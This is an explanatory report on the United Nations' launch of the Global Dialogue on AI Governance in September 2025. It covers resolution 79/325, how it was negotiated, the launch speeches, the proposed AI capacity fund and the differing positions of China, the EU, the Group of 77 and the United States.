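# The United Nations launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, 25 September 2025

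## Why did the UN create a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and what may it do?

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual United Nations forum where governments, companies, scientists and civil society groups discuss how countries should govern artificial intelligence. Annalena Baerbock, the President of the UN General Assembly, launched it on 25 September 2025 at a three-hour informal meeting in New York. The Assembly, where all 193 UN member states have a seat, had created the forum a month earlier in resolution 79/325, along with a panel of scientists who report to the forum each year.

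### Who took part in AI governance before 2025

The case for a UN forum rested largely on how many countries had no part in existing AI governance initiatives. In 2023 the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of outside experts, began to study international AI governance. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), shows which countries had joined a sample of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20 (both 2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none.

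Because one of the seven items was a G7 statement, no country outside the G7 could have been involved in all seven. The Advisory Body also excluded UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, and it did not count a country as involved merely because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. The 118 countries were therefore missing from a set of selective groups, but not from every international text on AI. The UN's concept note for the launch, *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), repeats the number without that qualification. The regional split is harder to attribute to these counting choices. Of the 118 countries, 48 belonged to the UN's African Group, 44 to the Asia-Pacific group, 25 to the Latin American and Caribbean group, one to the Eastern European group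 and none to the Western group.

The Advisory Body argued that this was unfair to people whom AI affects but who have no say in its rules. It also saw practical risks because AI systems cross borders. If only some countries agree on rules, the rest may compete by lowering their standards on safety and rights, and separate groups of countries may adopt incompatible rules.

### From a proposal to a resolution

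The Advisory Body recommended, as one remedy, a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. One meeting would focus more on opportunities and the other more on risks. Participants would compare good practice, look for common understandings that would help their rules work together (interoperability), and discuss the findings of a new scientific panel. They could also voluntarily report AI incidents that had overstretched a state's agencies. The Advisory Body compared the arrangement to climate diplomacy, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the science and governments discuss policy at the UN climate conference.

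States took up both ideas the same month, when they adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* on 22 September 2024. The Compact is an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. States committed to setting up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, but they decided little about the Dialogue except that it would be open to "all relevant stakeholders" and held alongside other UN events. They left the details to a separate negotiation under two co-facilitators, the ambassadors who chair such talks and circulate the drafts. In November 2024 the Assembly's then President, Philémon Yang, appointed Héctor Gómez of Spain and Maritza Chan of Costa Rica, as Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025).

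Talks opened on 17 January 2025. According to the timeline in the United Nations' *Panel y Diálogo sobre Inteligencia Artificial*, the co-facilitators published an outline in February and a first full draft in March, went through that draft with delegations five times, and then issued four revisions between 15 May and 17 July. Outside organisations had three weeks in February to send written proposals.

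Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) presented the fourth revision to delegations as the final draft. They placed it under a silence procedure, meaning it would go through unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the following day. Presumably at least one did, because a fifth revision followed, and the text that states eventually adopted differs from revision 4 at its most sensitive point. The fifth revision, whose file name carries the date 1 August, came with the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025), dated 19 August.

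The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the UN's record of the adopted text. The concept note for the launch wrongly dates the resolution to September. The Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* wrongly names the United States as sponsor, with 123 co-sponsors. The Assembly's record of the draft shows that the Assembly's President submitted it. The sponsorship error probably comes from an earlier AI resolution, of March 2024, which the United States did sponsor with 123 others, as PBS News reported in *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is ...* (2024).

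States adopted the resolution without a vote, but not all of them agreed with every line. In the automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), Argentina's delegate dissociates the country from the whole text, and the American delegate dissociates the United States only from its references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance*, a reprint of a UN News story, nevertheless reports that member states endorsed the resolution unanimously.

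### What resolution 79/325 provides

In the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), states set up the Global Dialogue as a platform to discuss international cooperation and share best practices (paragraph 4). They gave it two broad aims, to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides between and within countries, and they named seven topics:

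- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- capacity gaps, meaning shortages of the skills, computing power and access that developing countries need in order to use AI;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- the interoperability of different approaches to AI governance;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI systems;
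- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

The list follows the word "including", so participants may raise other subjects. The Advisory Body had wanted voluntary reporting of AI incidents, but this is not among the seven subjects listed. UN News still described it as a purpose of the forum on the day of the launch.

Sessions take place once a year, half as often as the Advisory Body had proposed. They last up to two days and alternate between Geneva and New York (paragraph 5). Each has a plenary meeting for all participants, which includes a segment for senior government figures, as well as thematic discussions and a presentation by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

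The Scientific Panel is meant to give those discussions a shared body of evidence. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them to serve for three years in a personal capacity. Once a year they must summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in a report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they may set out what the evidence implies for a policy but may not tell governments which policy to choose. They present the report at the Global Dialogue. The resolution gives participants there no power to approve or amend it, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line.

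The Assembly scheduled a launch meeting and chose the venues for two sessions (paragraph 6). The 2026 session would take place in Geneva alongside the AI for Good Global Summit of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, and the 2027 session in New York alongside a UN forum on science, technology and innovation. For each session, the Assembly's President appoints two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards (paragraph 7). The summary is the Co-Chairs' own account of the discussion and is not binding, and states do not negotiate or adopt it.

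The Co-Chairs of the second session must consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance (paragraph 8). These would then contribute to the Assembly's high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, during the session that begins in September 2027.

Funding is the weakest part of the design. States asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies within existing resources (paragraph 10) and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, for instance to cover travel for participants from developing countries (paragraph 11). At the adoption meeting, a Secretariat official estimated new costs of $12,800 for 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year after that, excluding travel. The official could not yet estimate the cost of the Panel's meetings or the Dialogue's sessions, because their format was undecided,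 and warned that the UN's ability to carry out the mandate would depend on available cash. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, see a danger that technology companies could turn large gifts into political influence. The resolution's only safeguard against this is that voluntary contributions must be public.

The resolution leaves the forum's future after 2027 open. It sets no expiry date but names no venue for a third session. During the review of the Compact, the Assembly "may" consider whether to continue both bodies' terms of reference (paragraph 12).

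### No military AI and no binding rules

In the preamble, states confined the resolution and all activities of the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. The co-facilitators made this wording stricter during the talks. Revision 2 only described the Compact as concerning the non-military domain, revision 3 applied the limit to the resolution itself, and revision 4 extended it to everything the two bodies do. The limit therefore excludes autonomous weapons and AI for choosing military targets, but it does not exclude police use of AI. Russia's delegate drew attention to the limit at the adoption meeting and argued that states already discuss military AI elsewhere, above all in the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

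The forum cannot make binding rules on civilian AI either. Under paragraph 4, its participants discuss, share and exchange, but do not make decisions. The Assembly could hardly have given them more power, because its own resolutions are recommendations to states, except on internal matters such as the UN budget. To bind themselves, states would have to negotiate and ratify a treaty, such as the Council of Europe's AI convention. Mishra and Manger see that convention as a necessary complement to the UN process because it offers a legal grounding that the resolution cannot. Governments could use the Global Dialogue to discuss whether the world needs broader legal frameworks, as Mishra and Manger suggest, but they would have to write those frameworks elsewhere.

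### What states bargained over

Because the forum cannot make rules, much of the negotiation was about what its sessions should produce. Revisions 2, 3 and 4 of the United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* are available for comparison with the final text, and paragraph 8 is different in each one.

| Version | What should follow from the sessions |
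|---|---|
| Revision 2, 4 June 2025 | A chapter on AI governance in the review of the Compact |
| Revision 3, 24 June 2025 | A separate resolution on AI governance, which the Assembly would adopt before the review |
| Revision 4, 17 July 2025 | A declaration of common understandings, which governments would negotiate and others could endorse |
| Final text, 26 August 2025 | Common understandings, which the Co-Chairs of the second session would seek through consultations among governments |

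The resolution in revision 3 was contentious, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a project that follows digital policy. CADE also regards the last step, from a declaration to common understandings, as the most significant change after revision 4. Resolutions and declarations have agreed wording that diplomats can quote in later negotiations, while common understandings need not take any particular form. "Negotiations" also became "consultations", and companies and civil society groups lost the chance to endorse the result, though the Co-Chairs must take their contributions into account. The duty to seek agreement remained, but it now falls to the people who run the forum rather than, as in revision 4, the diplomats in charge of the Compact's review.

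Statements at the adoption meeting suggest what the different sides had wanted. The Group of 77 (2025), the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, said in its statement with China that it had pressed for "a clear outcome for the dialogue". Iran's delegate regretted that the text left out the group's request for a negotiated outcome every two years. The United States saw no need to agree on common understandings. The European Union, whose priorities were an independent Panel and a forum open to participants other than governments, was "not entirely satisfied" but joined the consensus.

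States also bargained over seats on the Scientific Panel. Revision 2 had no limit on how many members could come from one country. In revision 3 the co-facilitators set a maximum of two per nationality, and in revision 4 they replaced that with a maximum of two per affiliation. Under a limit on affiliation alone, a country with many strong universities and companies could have filled a large share of the 40 seats. The final text has both limits, so no country can have more than two members. Britain's delegate accepted this to keep the Panel geographically balanced, but said for the record that the limit gives no country a right to a seat and no government a role in designating members.

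## What happened at the launch meeting, and what did the UN's leaders announce?

The launch meeting took place in the Trusteeship Council Chamber at UN Headquarters from 3 to 6 p.m., during the week when presidents and ministers come to New York for the General Assembly's annual general debate. The United Nations' *Delegates Handbook* (2025) lists high-level Assembly meetings on noncommunicable diseases and on youth for the same day. The concept note, the United Nations' *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025), schedules a 45-minute opening segment, a 125-minute plenary segment and a ten-minute closing summary.

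The programme for the opening listed seven speakers. Annalena Baerbock and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, came first. Ministers from Spain and Costa Rica, the co-facilitators of resolution 79/325, followed, and then representatives of Bhutan, the United Arab Emirates and China, who were to give examples of how AI could help economies in the Global South to grow. The theme of the plenary was "Building Agile, Responsive and Inclusive International AI Governance for Humanity", and the organisers asked speakers to address four questions:

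- What risks, challenges and opportunities does AI create at the international level?
- Which international arrangements could speed up innovation while closing divides between countries and protecting human rights?
- How can international cooperation keep up with rapid changes in the technology and the industry?
- How can scientists, companies and civil society best help government officials who lack expertise in AI?

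None of the four asks how the Global Dialogue itself should work, but participants could also share their expectations for the first session, according to IISD (2025), a research institute on sustainable development.

### What "informal" means at the General Assembly

The launch meeting could not adopt any text because it was informal, and the Assembly can take decisions only in formal meetings. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs explains in a handbook for delegates that the Assembly's rules of procedure do not govern informal meetings, although chairs often follow them.

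The meeting's informal status made it easier to include speakers from outside government. Civil society groups may speak in a formal plenary only if an Assembly resolution or decision provides for it, but the chair of an informal meeting can let them speak. The organisers planned to place these speakers at regular intervals among the states, whereas most observers at formal meetings have to wait until the states have finished.

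The meeting probably has no official record. Rule 58 of the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* requires the Secretariat to draw up verbatim records of Assembly meetings, but the rules do not bind informal ones like this. The remaining sources for what speakers said are the webcast, delegations' submitted statements and press reports.

The General Assembly scheduled the launch meeting in resolution 79/325, something it does only occasionally for informal meetings. UN Photo's *High-level Meeting to Launch Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the event under "Side Events", which understates its standing.

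### How many countries could speak

The launch meeting was too short for all 193 member states to speak individually, although a UN News story reprinted by Global Issues described it that day as the first time they would all have a say in how international AI governance develops. Individual delegations had three minutes each and speakers for a group of states had five, after which the microphone would cut off automatically. At three minutes each, 193 statements would have taken 579 minutes. The meeting was scheduled for 125 minutes, enough for 41 statements with no pauses between speakers. UN agencies, companies and civil society groups shared that time, so fewer than 41 states could speak individually.

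A single five-minute group statement can represent most of the world's countries. The Group of 77 and China, for example, had 134 members when the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs wrote its handbook. But a bloc can put forward only what its members agree on, so a country with an unusual concern needs its own speaking slot.

Even a delegation with a speaking slot could not cover much. The UN asks speakers to keep to 100 to 120 words a minute so that interpreters can follow, so a three-minute statement is 300 to 360 words, or at most 90 words for each of the four questions. Delegations that ran out of time could not count on publishing their text instead, because the UN posts only delivered statements in its daily journal.

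These figures describe the plan, which the meeting did not follow exactly. The programme listed Lana Zaki Nusseibeh, a minister of state, as the speaker for the United Arab Emirates. *UAE champions responsible, inclusive AI governance*, a report in the Emirati magazine Al Jundi, instead names Thani Al Zeyoudi, the minister of foreign trade. In her speech, Baerbock also referred to a film that the audience had just seen but that the programme does not mention. The first four speakers appeared as planned, according to the footage list in UNifeed's *UNGA80 / AI GOVERNANCE GLOBAL DIALOGUE* (2025).

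The programme listed Joon Baek of Youth for Privacy to give the closing summary. An earlier OECD profile, *Joon Baek*, describes him as a software engineer who runs a youth organisation focused on cybersecurity and privacy. CADE's *UN launches Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that a youth delegate, presumably Baek, ended the meeting by stressing that today's decisions will directly affect younger generations.

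### Baerbock's three challenges

In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Baerbock (2025) compared AI to the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and the internet, but argued that change now comes two or three times as fast. She gave examples of its benefits, such as detecting a rare cancer in seconds, and of its harms, such as hidden biases that deprive people of jobs. She also cited AI tools that UN agencies already use, including a World Food Programme map that predicts and tracks hunger risk in more than 90 countries. She then set out three challenges.

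The first was concentration. Baerbock said a handful of companies control nearly half of global research, and only a few countries host the data centres that power AI. She gave no source for the research figure and did not say whether it covered all research or only research on AI. She proposed building capacity everywhere and giving all nations a say.

Her second challenge was governance. She argued that AI moves too fast for current rules and that governance must become "both fast enough and fair enough". Those two demands are hard to meet together because getting 193 states to agree takes time. States took eleven months to go from the Global Digital Compact to a resolution that set up a discussion forum and a panel. Guterres viewed the same period more positively, praising the move "from principles to practice" in twelve months as multilateralism at its best.

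Her third challenge was sustainability. She said AI could worsen the climate crisis unless clean power meets its demand for energy. Neither energy nor the environment is among the seven topics that states named in resolution 79/325, and Guterres mentioned neither in his speech. Governments can still raise them at the Global Dialogue.

### Guterres's three pillars

Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, described a global system for AI that rests on policy, science and capacity. The Global Dialogue is the policy pillar, and he gave it three goals:

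- to help make AI systems safe and trustworthy, with international law, human rights and proper oversight as the basis;
- to make different countries' rules more interoperable;
- to encourage open innovation, including open-source tools and shared resources that everyone can use.

All three goals draw on the topics in resolution 79/325. States had agreed only to discuss those topics, but Guterres presented them as results the forum should help bring about. On interoperability, he spoke of "aligning rules", which goes further than making different rules work together. He also called the Global Dialogue the world's principal venue for collective attention to AI, while promising it would complement the work of the OECD, the G7 and regional organisations.

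His most ambitious claim was that every country would, for the first time, have "a seat at the table of AI". This is true if it means a regular intergovernmental forum on AI governance open to every UN member, but every member could already take part in AI diplomacy when the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The forum is also of limited use to governments that cannot afford to send anyone, and states had left travel support to voluntary donations.

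The science pillar is the Scientific Panel. Guterres opened its call for candidates, which the United Nations had promised in August, and scientists from all regions and disciplines could apply until 31 October, IISD reported.

The Panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, just over eight months after applications closed, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Guterres had called the Panel an "early-warning system and evidence engine". "Evidence engine" fits its mandate better, because a yearly summary of existing research is a slow way to warn people about a technology that changes within months.

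For the capacity pillar, he said he would soon begin consulting member states, potential funders and partners on a Global Fund for AI Capacity Development. This was the day's other new announcement, although the idea of a fund was older.

### The proposed fund for AI capacity

In 2024, the High-level Advisory Body recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". States then asked Guterres, in the Global Digital Compact, to propose voluntary ways to pay for capacity-building. He did so in the report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2 July 2025), which sorts countries into five tiers because those with little AI capacity cannot raise money the same way as those with more.

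| Tier | Typical situation | Suitable sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Weak electricity and internet supply, few experts, usually no national AI strategy | Domestic revenue, philanthropy and aid |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or government, early pilot projects | Domestic revenue, philanthropy and aid |
| 2, "AI ready" | Mid-sized computing facilities, new start-ups | A mix of philanthropy, development banks and public-private partnerships |
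| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use of AI by government and business | A similar mix, with more room for private investment |
| 4, "AI developers" | Large AI models and advanced research of their own | Mainly private investment and loans |

The fund would concentrate on tier 0, where private investors expect too little return. It would pay for what Guterres calls a "minimum irreducible" capacity: enough skills, computing power, data and existing AI models for a country to start experimenting, along with a national strategy and participation in international cooperation. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

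Other funders had already announced much larger sums, but Guterres doubted that the money would reach everyone. In early 2025, for example, a summit on AI in Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund. Even if that fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might receive nothing. He also noted that several funders had not made clear where their money would come from.

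He suggested an initial $1 billion to $3 billion to help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. An even split among the 92 countries the UN classes as vulnerable would give each about $11 million to $33 million. The report therefore recommends that the poorest countries start with modest local computing and rented cloud services, with larger national facilities coming later.

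#### Where the money could come from

Governments and foundations would provide the core funding. Guterres also proposed that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would take $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate, or $2 trillion at the higher. He cited as a precedent an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health organisation. The comparison is not very encouraging, because that charge took nearly two decades to raise what the new fund might need at the outset. Platforms could also stop donating at any time, since Guterres ruled out a tax.

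Another option is to borrow against future aid, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does. Donor governments sign binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi can spend the proceeds immediately. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years. To do the same for AI, governments would first have to make similarly binding pledges. The report also raises the idea of debt swaps, in which creditors cancel part of a country's debt if its government invests an equivalent amount in AI.

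A steering committee that included donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide the fund, and independent experts would assess its investments. Guterres also proposed a platform where funders could coordinate their projects and a service to match countries with non-cash help, such as computing credits and training. Companies could offer their services cheaply in return for access to new markets and talent. The concern about corporate influence that Mishra and Manger had raised about donations to the UN bodies applies here too, because a country that builds its first AI systems on one company's services may find it hard to change supplier later. The report's main protection is that countries would receive such help only at their own request and in line with their national strategies.

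#### Where the fund stands

The fund was still a proposal in the first half of 2026. The UN's progress tracker for the Compact, *Objective 5.9*, lists the submission of the financing report as a completed milestone. In February, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund, the top of his original range (eTrade for all, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*). In May, CCG, a research centre in Delhi, and GNI, a digital-rights coalition, urged the Global Dialogue to take the proposal forward and find ways to finance it (CCG and GNI, 2026).

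It had probably not advanced much further by late 2026. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to decide whether to keep pursuing it.

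## What did governments and companies say, and where did they disagree?

Governments at the launch meeting mostly welcomed the Global Dialogue. They disagreed about how central the UN should be to AI governance, and about whether the forum should focus first on helping poorer countries or on human rights. The United States stayed away, having told the Security Council the day before that it rejected global governance of AI.

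### How central should the UN be?

China wanted the largest role for the UN. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) backed the UN as "the main channel in global AI governance". He also hoped that countries would coordinate their rules and technical standards and gradually build a global framework. The Global Dialogue cannot adopt such a framework, so China evidently sees it as an early step towards something stronger.

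Spain, which had led the negotiations with Costa Rica, also wanted the UN to lead. In *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno, Pedro Sánchez* (2025), the Spanish prime minister described the UN as the legitimate and inclusive place to build consensus. He argued that AI was too powerful to leave to private interests or authoritarian regimes, which was not China's reason for supporting the UN. In La Moncloa's official English summary of the speech, *Pedro Sánchez supports the UN's push for multilateral governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI is "unstoppable but cannot be ungovernable".

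Sánchez compared the new forum to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the UN promoted in 1957, and noted that no country has used nuclear weapons against another since then. The comparison is weak because no country had used them between 1945 and 1957 either. The IAEA also has inspectors who check what states do with nuclear material, whereas the Global Dialogue has no power to inspect anything.

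He did offer practical support. Spain had made a voluntary contribution of €3 million, although he did not say how much would go to the Global Dialogue. He also proposed that Spain host the Scientific Panel's first meeting. Valencia would house a UN "AI for Humanity Lab".

The European Union was more cautious than Spain, one of its members. Speaking for all 27 countries, Latvia's foreign minister called the UN "an appropriate forum" for dealing with the global impact of new technologies (Braže, 2025, *Statement on behalf of the European Union and its Member States*). The wording leaves room for other forums, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. The EU expected the annual sessions to provide "tailored exchanges" that would bring gradual progress, and it wanted UN agencies to avoid duplicating one another's work. It already has binding rules in the AI Act, which may explain why it showed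 less interest than China in a global framework. Braže offered to share the EU's experience with that law.

Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, stressed that every member state would take part in the conversation regardless of its size or level of development, according to UNifeed.

### China's five principles and its own AI organisation

Ma set out five principles for AI governance, which he linked to the Global Governance Initiative that President Xi Jinping had proposed shortly before at a summit in Tianjin:

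- Sovereign equality: every country has a right to develop AI, and all should share equally in decisions and benefits.
- International rule of law: countries should follow the UN Charter, avoid stretching the idea of national security too far, and keep AI from becoming "an instrument of hegemony".
- Multilateralism: the UN should be the main channel for AI governance.
- A people-centred approach: AI should advance human civilisation and help all countries to develop.
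- Real actions: countries should carry out what they have agreed, including the Global Digital Compact.

The warning about national security was probably aimed at the United States, which restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Ma had been more direct in the Security Council, where he condemned "high fences around a small yard", an allusion to an American phrase for strict controls on a few sensitive technologies. In *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, Laura Caroli and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington interpret that remark as a clear reference to the export controls.

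At the launch, Ma spoke of the rights of countries but did not mention human rights. The day before, he had mentioned them only briefly, when he told the Security Council that AI must respect people's dignity, rights and interests.

China was also promoting its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it had proposed in July 2025. Ma presented WAICO as an answer to calls from developing countries. He hoped that it and the Global Dialogue would reinforce each other in spreading the benefits of AI and narrowing the divide between countries. This could work if WAICO ran training and technical projects while the UN forum dealt with policy, but Ma did not explain how the two would divide their tasks. If countries also used WAICO to write rules or standards, it would compete with the UN forum that China calls the main channel.

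China already offers some of this help directly. Ma cited training courses for developing countries and an "AI Plus" cooperation initiative that China had announced two days before the launch. In the Security Council, he promised 200 capacity-building programmes on AI and the digital economy.

CSIS argues that the Chinese Communist Party uses UN-based governance to weaken American leadership in AI and gain soft power, and that standards requiring broad international agreement would dilute American influence. CSIS also notes that China had taken much the same position at the Bletchley and Paris summits, so its support for the UN was not simply a reaction to the American withdrawal. Developing countries have their own reasons, separate from China's, to want a say in these rules.

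### Finance and technology, or human rights?

The Group of 77 and China, in a statement delivered by Iraq, focused on resources. The group wanted affordable finance, technology transfer, fair access to data, capacity-building and more cooperation among developing countries. It welcomed Guterres's report proposing ways to pay for AI capacity, and asked for "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes" from the Global Dialogue. Any such outcome would depend on governments, companies and funders acting voluntarily.

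Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, had described the gap to the Security Council the day before. According to the automatic transcript, United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he said that internet coverage was 38% in Africa, compared with a world average above 68%, and that the continent had 18% of the world's people but 1% of its data storage and processing capacity. Attaf also wanted the Global Dialogue to deal with military AI, which states had excluded from its mandate.

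The EU emphasised human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. Braže mentioned capacity-building, but she offered to share knowledge and experience and did not mention the financing report or new money. In its statement, the Group of 77 asked for ethical AI that complies with international law but did not mention human rights. Each side left out the other's main concern, although human rights and capacity gaps are both on the forum's agenda. The two statements do not contradict each other, but each session lasts only two days, so the Co-Chairs have to decide how much time each subject gets.

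Governments differed in a similar way over the Scientific Panel. The EU wanted members from many disciplines so that the Panel could assess AI's legal, ethical, cultural and economic effects as well as the technology. The Group of 77 was more interested in how developing countries could use the findings, for example to design their own policies and rely less on foreign technology. CSIS describes a broader split, in which many Western governments wanted an independent Panel chosen on merit, while many developing countries stressed the right of states to shape it.

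Several members of the Group of 77 also spoke separately. In *Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo*, Singapore's minister for digital development, Teo (2025), argued that governance and innovation can support each other if rules have a scientific basis and clear limits. She pointed to Singapore's national AI strategy, which drew on more than 300 experts, and welcomed the participation of companies and researchers in the Global Dialogue. Singapore also promised to publish its governance frameworks and training materials for other countries through a new Singapore Digital Gateway.

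India wanted developing countries and underrepresented communities to have a meaningful part in AI governance. According to the National Informatics Centre's *India Highlights Inclusive Approach to AI Governance at UN Headquarters*, the top official of India's IT ministry called for datasets in more languages and for cooperation to reduce gaps in skills and resources. He listed seven principles for AI, including "innovation over restraint". India supported the UN forum even though that principle is close to American policy.

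The United Arab Emirates and Bhutan presented a joint project, "AI for Development", as an example of what two countries could achieve by cooperating. It began in July with a two-day workshop in Bhutan's capital, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and Bhutan Launch “AI for Development” Initiative* (2025). Their partners were the consultancy Eurasia Group and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. Al Jundi reports that the project has already "unlocked solutions" in fields including agriculture, health and education, but gives no results. There were probably few to report only two months after the first workshop. The Emirati minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, wanted governments to encourage innovation and set guardrails at the same time.

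### Why the United States objected

CSIS reports that the United States was absent from the launch. On 24 September, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the US government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (quoted in Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

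Kratsios argued that broad regulation stifles innovation and encourages centralisation, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He would rather rely on free citizens, cooperation between political leaders and the independence of nations. He also dismissed concerns about social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" as ideological fixations that hinder progress.

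The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 adds a geopolitical reason. According to CSIS, the plan criticises international bodies for promoting burdensome regulation and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and warns of growing Chinese influence over them. The administration would rather spread American standards by exporting American technology. Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would sell complete packages of AI technology abroad and help partners use them to build "sovereign" AI systems.

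The American position was less absolute than his speech suggested. The State Department said it would advocate international approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC News report. The same report quotes President Trump telling the General Assembly that week that the United States would develop an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He hoped the UN could "play a constructive role". In August, the United States had also let the General Assembly adopt resolution 79/325 without a vote.

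The United States then hardened its position. In a statement to the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, it called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive". In February 2026 Kratsios told an AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He had earlier objected only to efforts by international bodies to assert control.

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) also criticised the Global Dialogue by name, as one of too many forums that maintain "a general atmosphere of fear". Sánchez had praised international oversight of nuclear technology, but Kratsios used nuclear power as a warning against excessive caution, saying that countries had left its potential unrealised for decades. He feared the same could happen to AI. He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from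 competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

#### Does the objection fit the Global Dialogue?

The objection to centralised control does not apply to the Global Dialogue, because the forum cannot make binding rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told NBC News that it was a "misrepresentation" to say that the UN was moving into AI regulation, which he said stays with sovereign states.

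The United States has better grounds to worry about where the discussions could lead. Ma wanted a global framework and common standards, Guterres spoke of aligning rules, and Panama's foreign minister told the Security Council that an international regulatory framework was urgently needed. Governments could use the Global Dialogue to build support for these ideas, though the United States could refuse to join any treaty that followed. Such a treaty could still affect American companies that do business in the countries that joined, but so can national laws and the EU's AI Act.

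In New Delhi, Kratsios warned countries against joining efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The first charge is far more plausible than the second.

Kratsios's complaint about fear has some basis. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, told the launch meeting that AI was the biggest threat humanity had faced, according to NBC News. But the statements of the Group of 77, Singapore, India and the Emirates dealt largely with economic opportunity. Kratsios spoke five months before the forum's first session, so he had little to judge it by except the launch, which his government had not attended.

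The United States and China both appealed to sovereignty. China took this to mean that every country is entitled to an equal part in making common rules, while the United States took it to mean that each country should make its own.

The United States also agreed with the Group of 77 about part of the problem. Kratsios said developing countries face two additional barriers, finance and a lack of technical expertise. He announced AI programmes at several American agencies, including the Export-Import Bank and the US International Development Finance Corporation, to help these countries pay for American technology. A new Tech Prosperity Corps within the Peace Corps would send volunteers to help them use it. The Group of 77 had asked for technology transfer and greater technological autonomy. Kratsios promised that buyers would own their infrastructure and keep control of their data, but they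 would still depend on American suppliers for chips and probably for upgrades.

### What Microsoft, Meta and civil society said

Two large American companies took part in the launch without their government. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for narrowing the gaps in AI capacity between countries and stressed the role of private investment in infrastructure, according to CSIS. In an interview for GZERO Media's *The AI divide* during the same General Assembly session, he argued that AI would either narrow or widen the world's economic divide, and that governments and companies would have to work together to include everyone. According to GZERO, almost four billion people lack the infrastructure to take part.

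Meta also favoured cooperation between governments and companies, but it sided more openly with the White House. It encouraged other countries to follow the example of America's AI Action Plan, CSIS reports. The plan is sceptical of UN governance.

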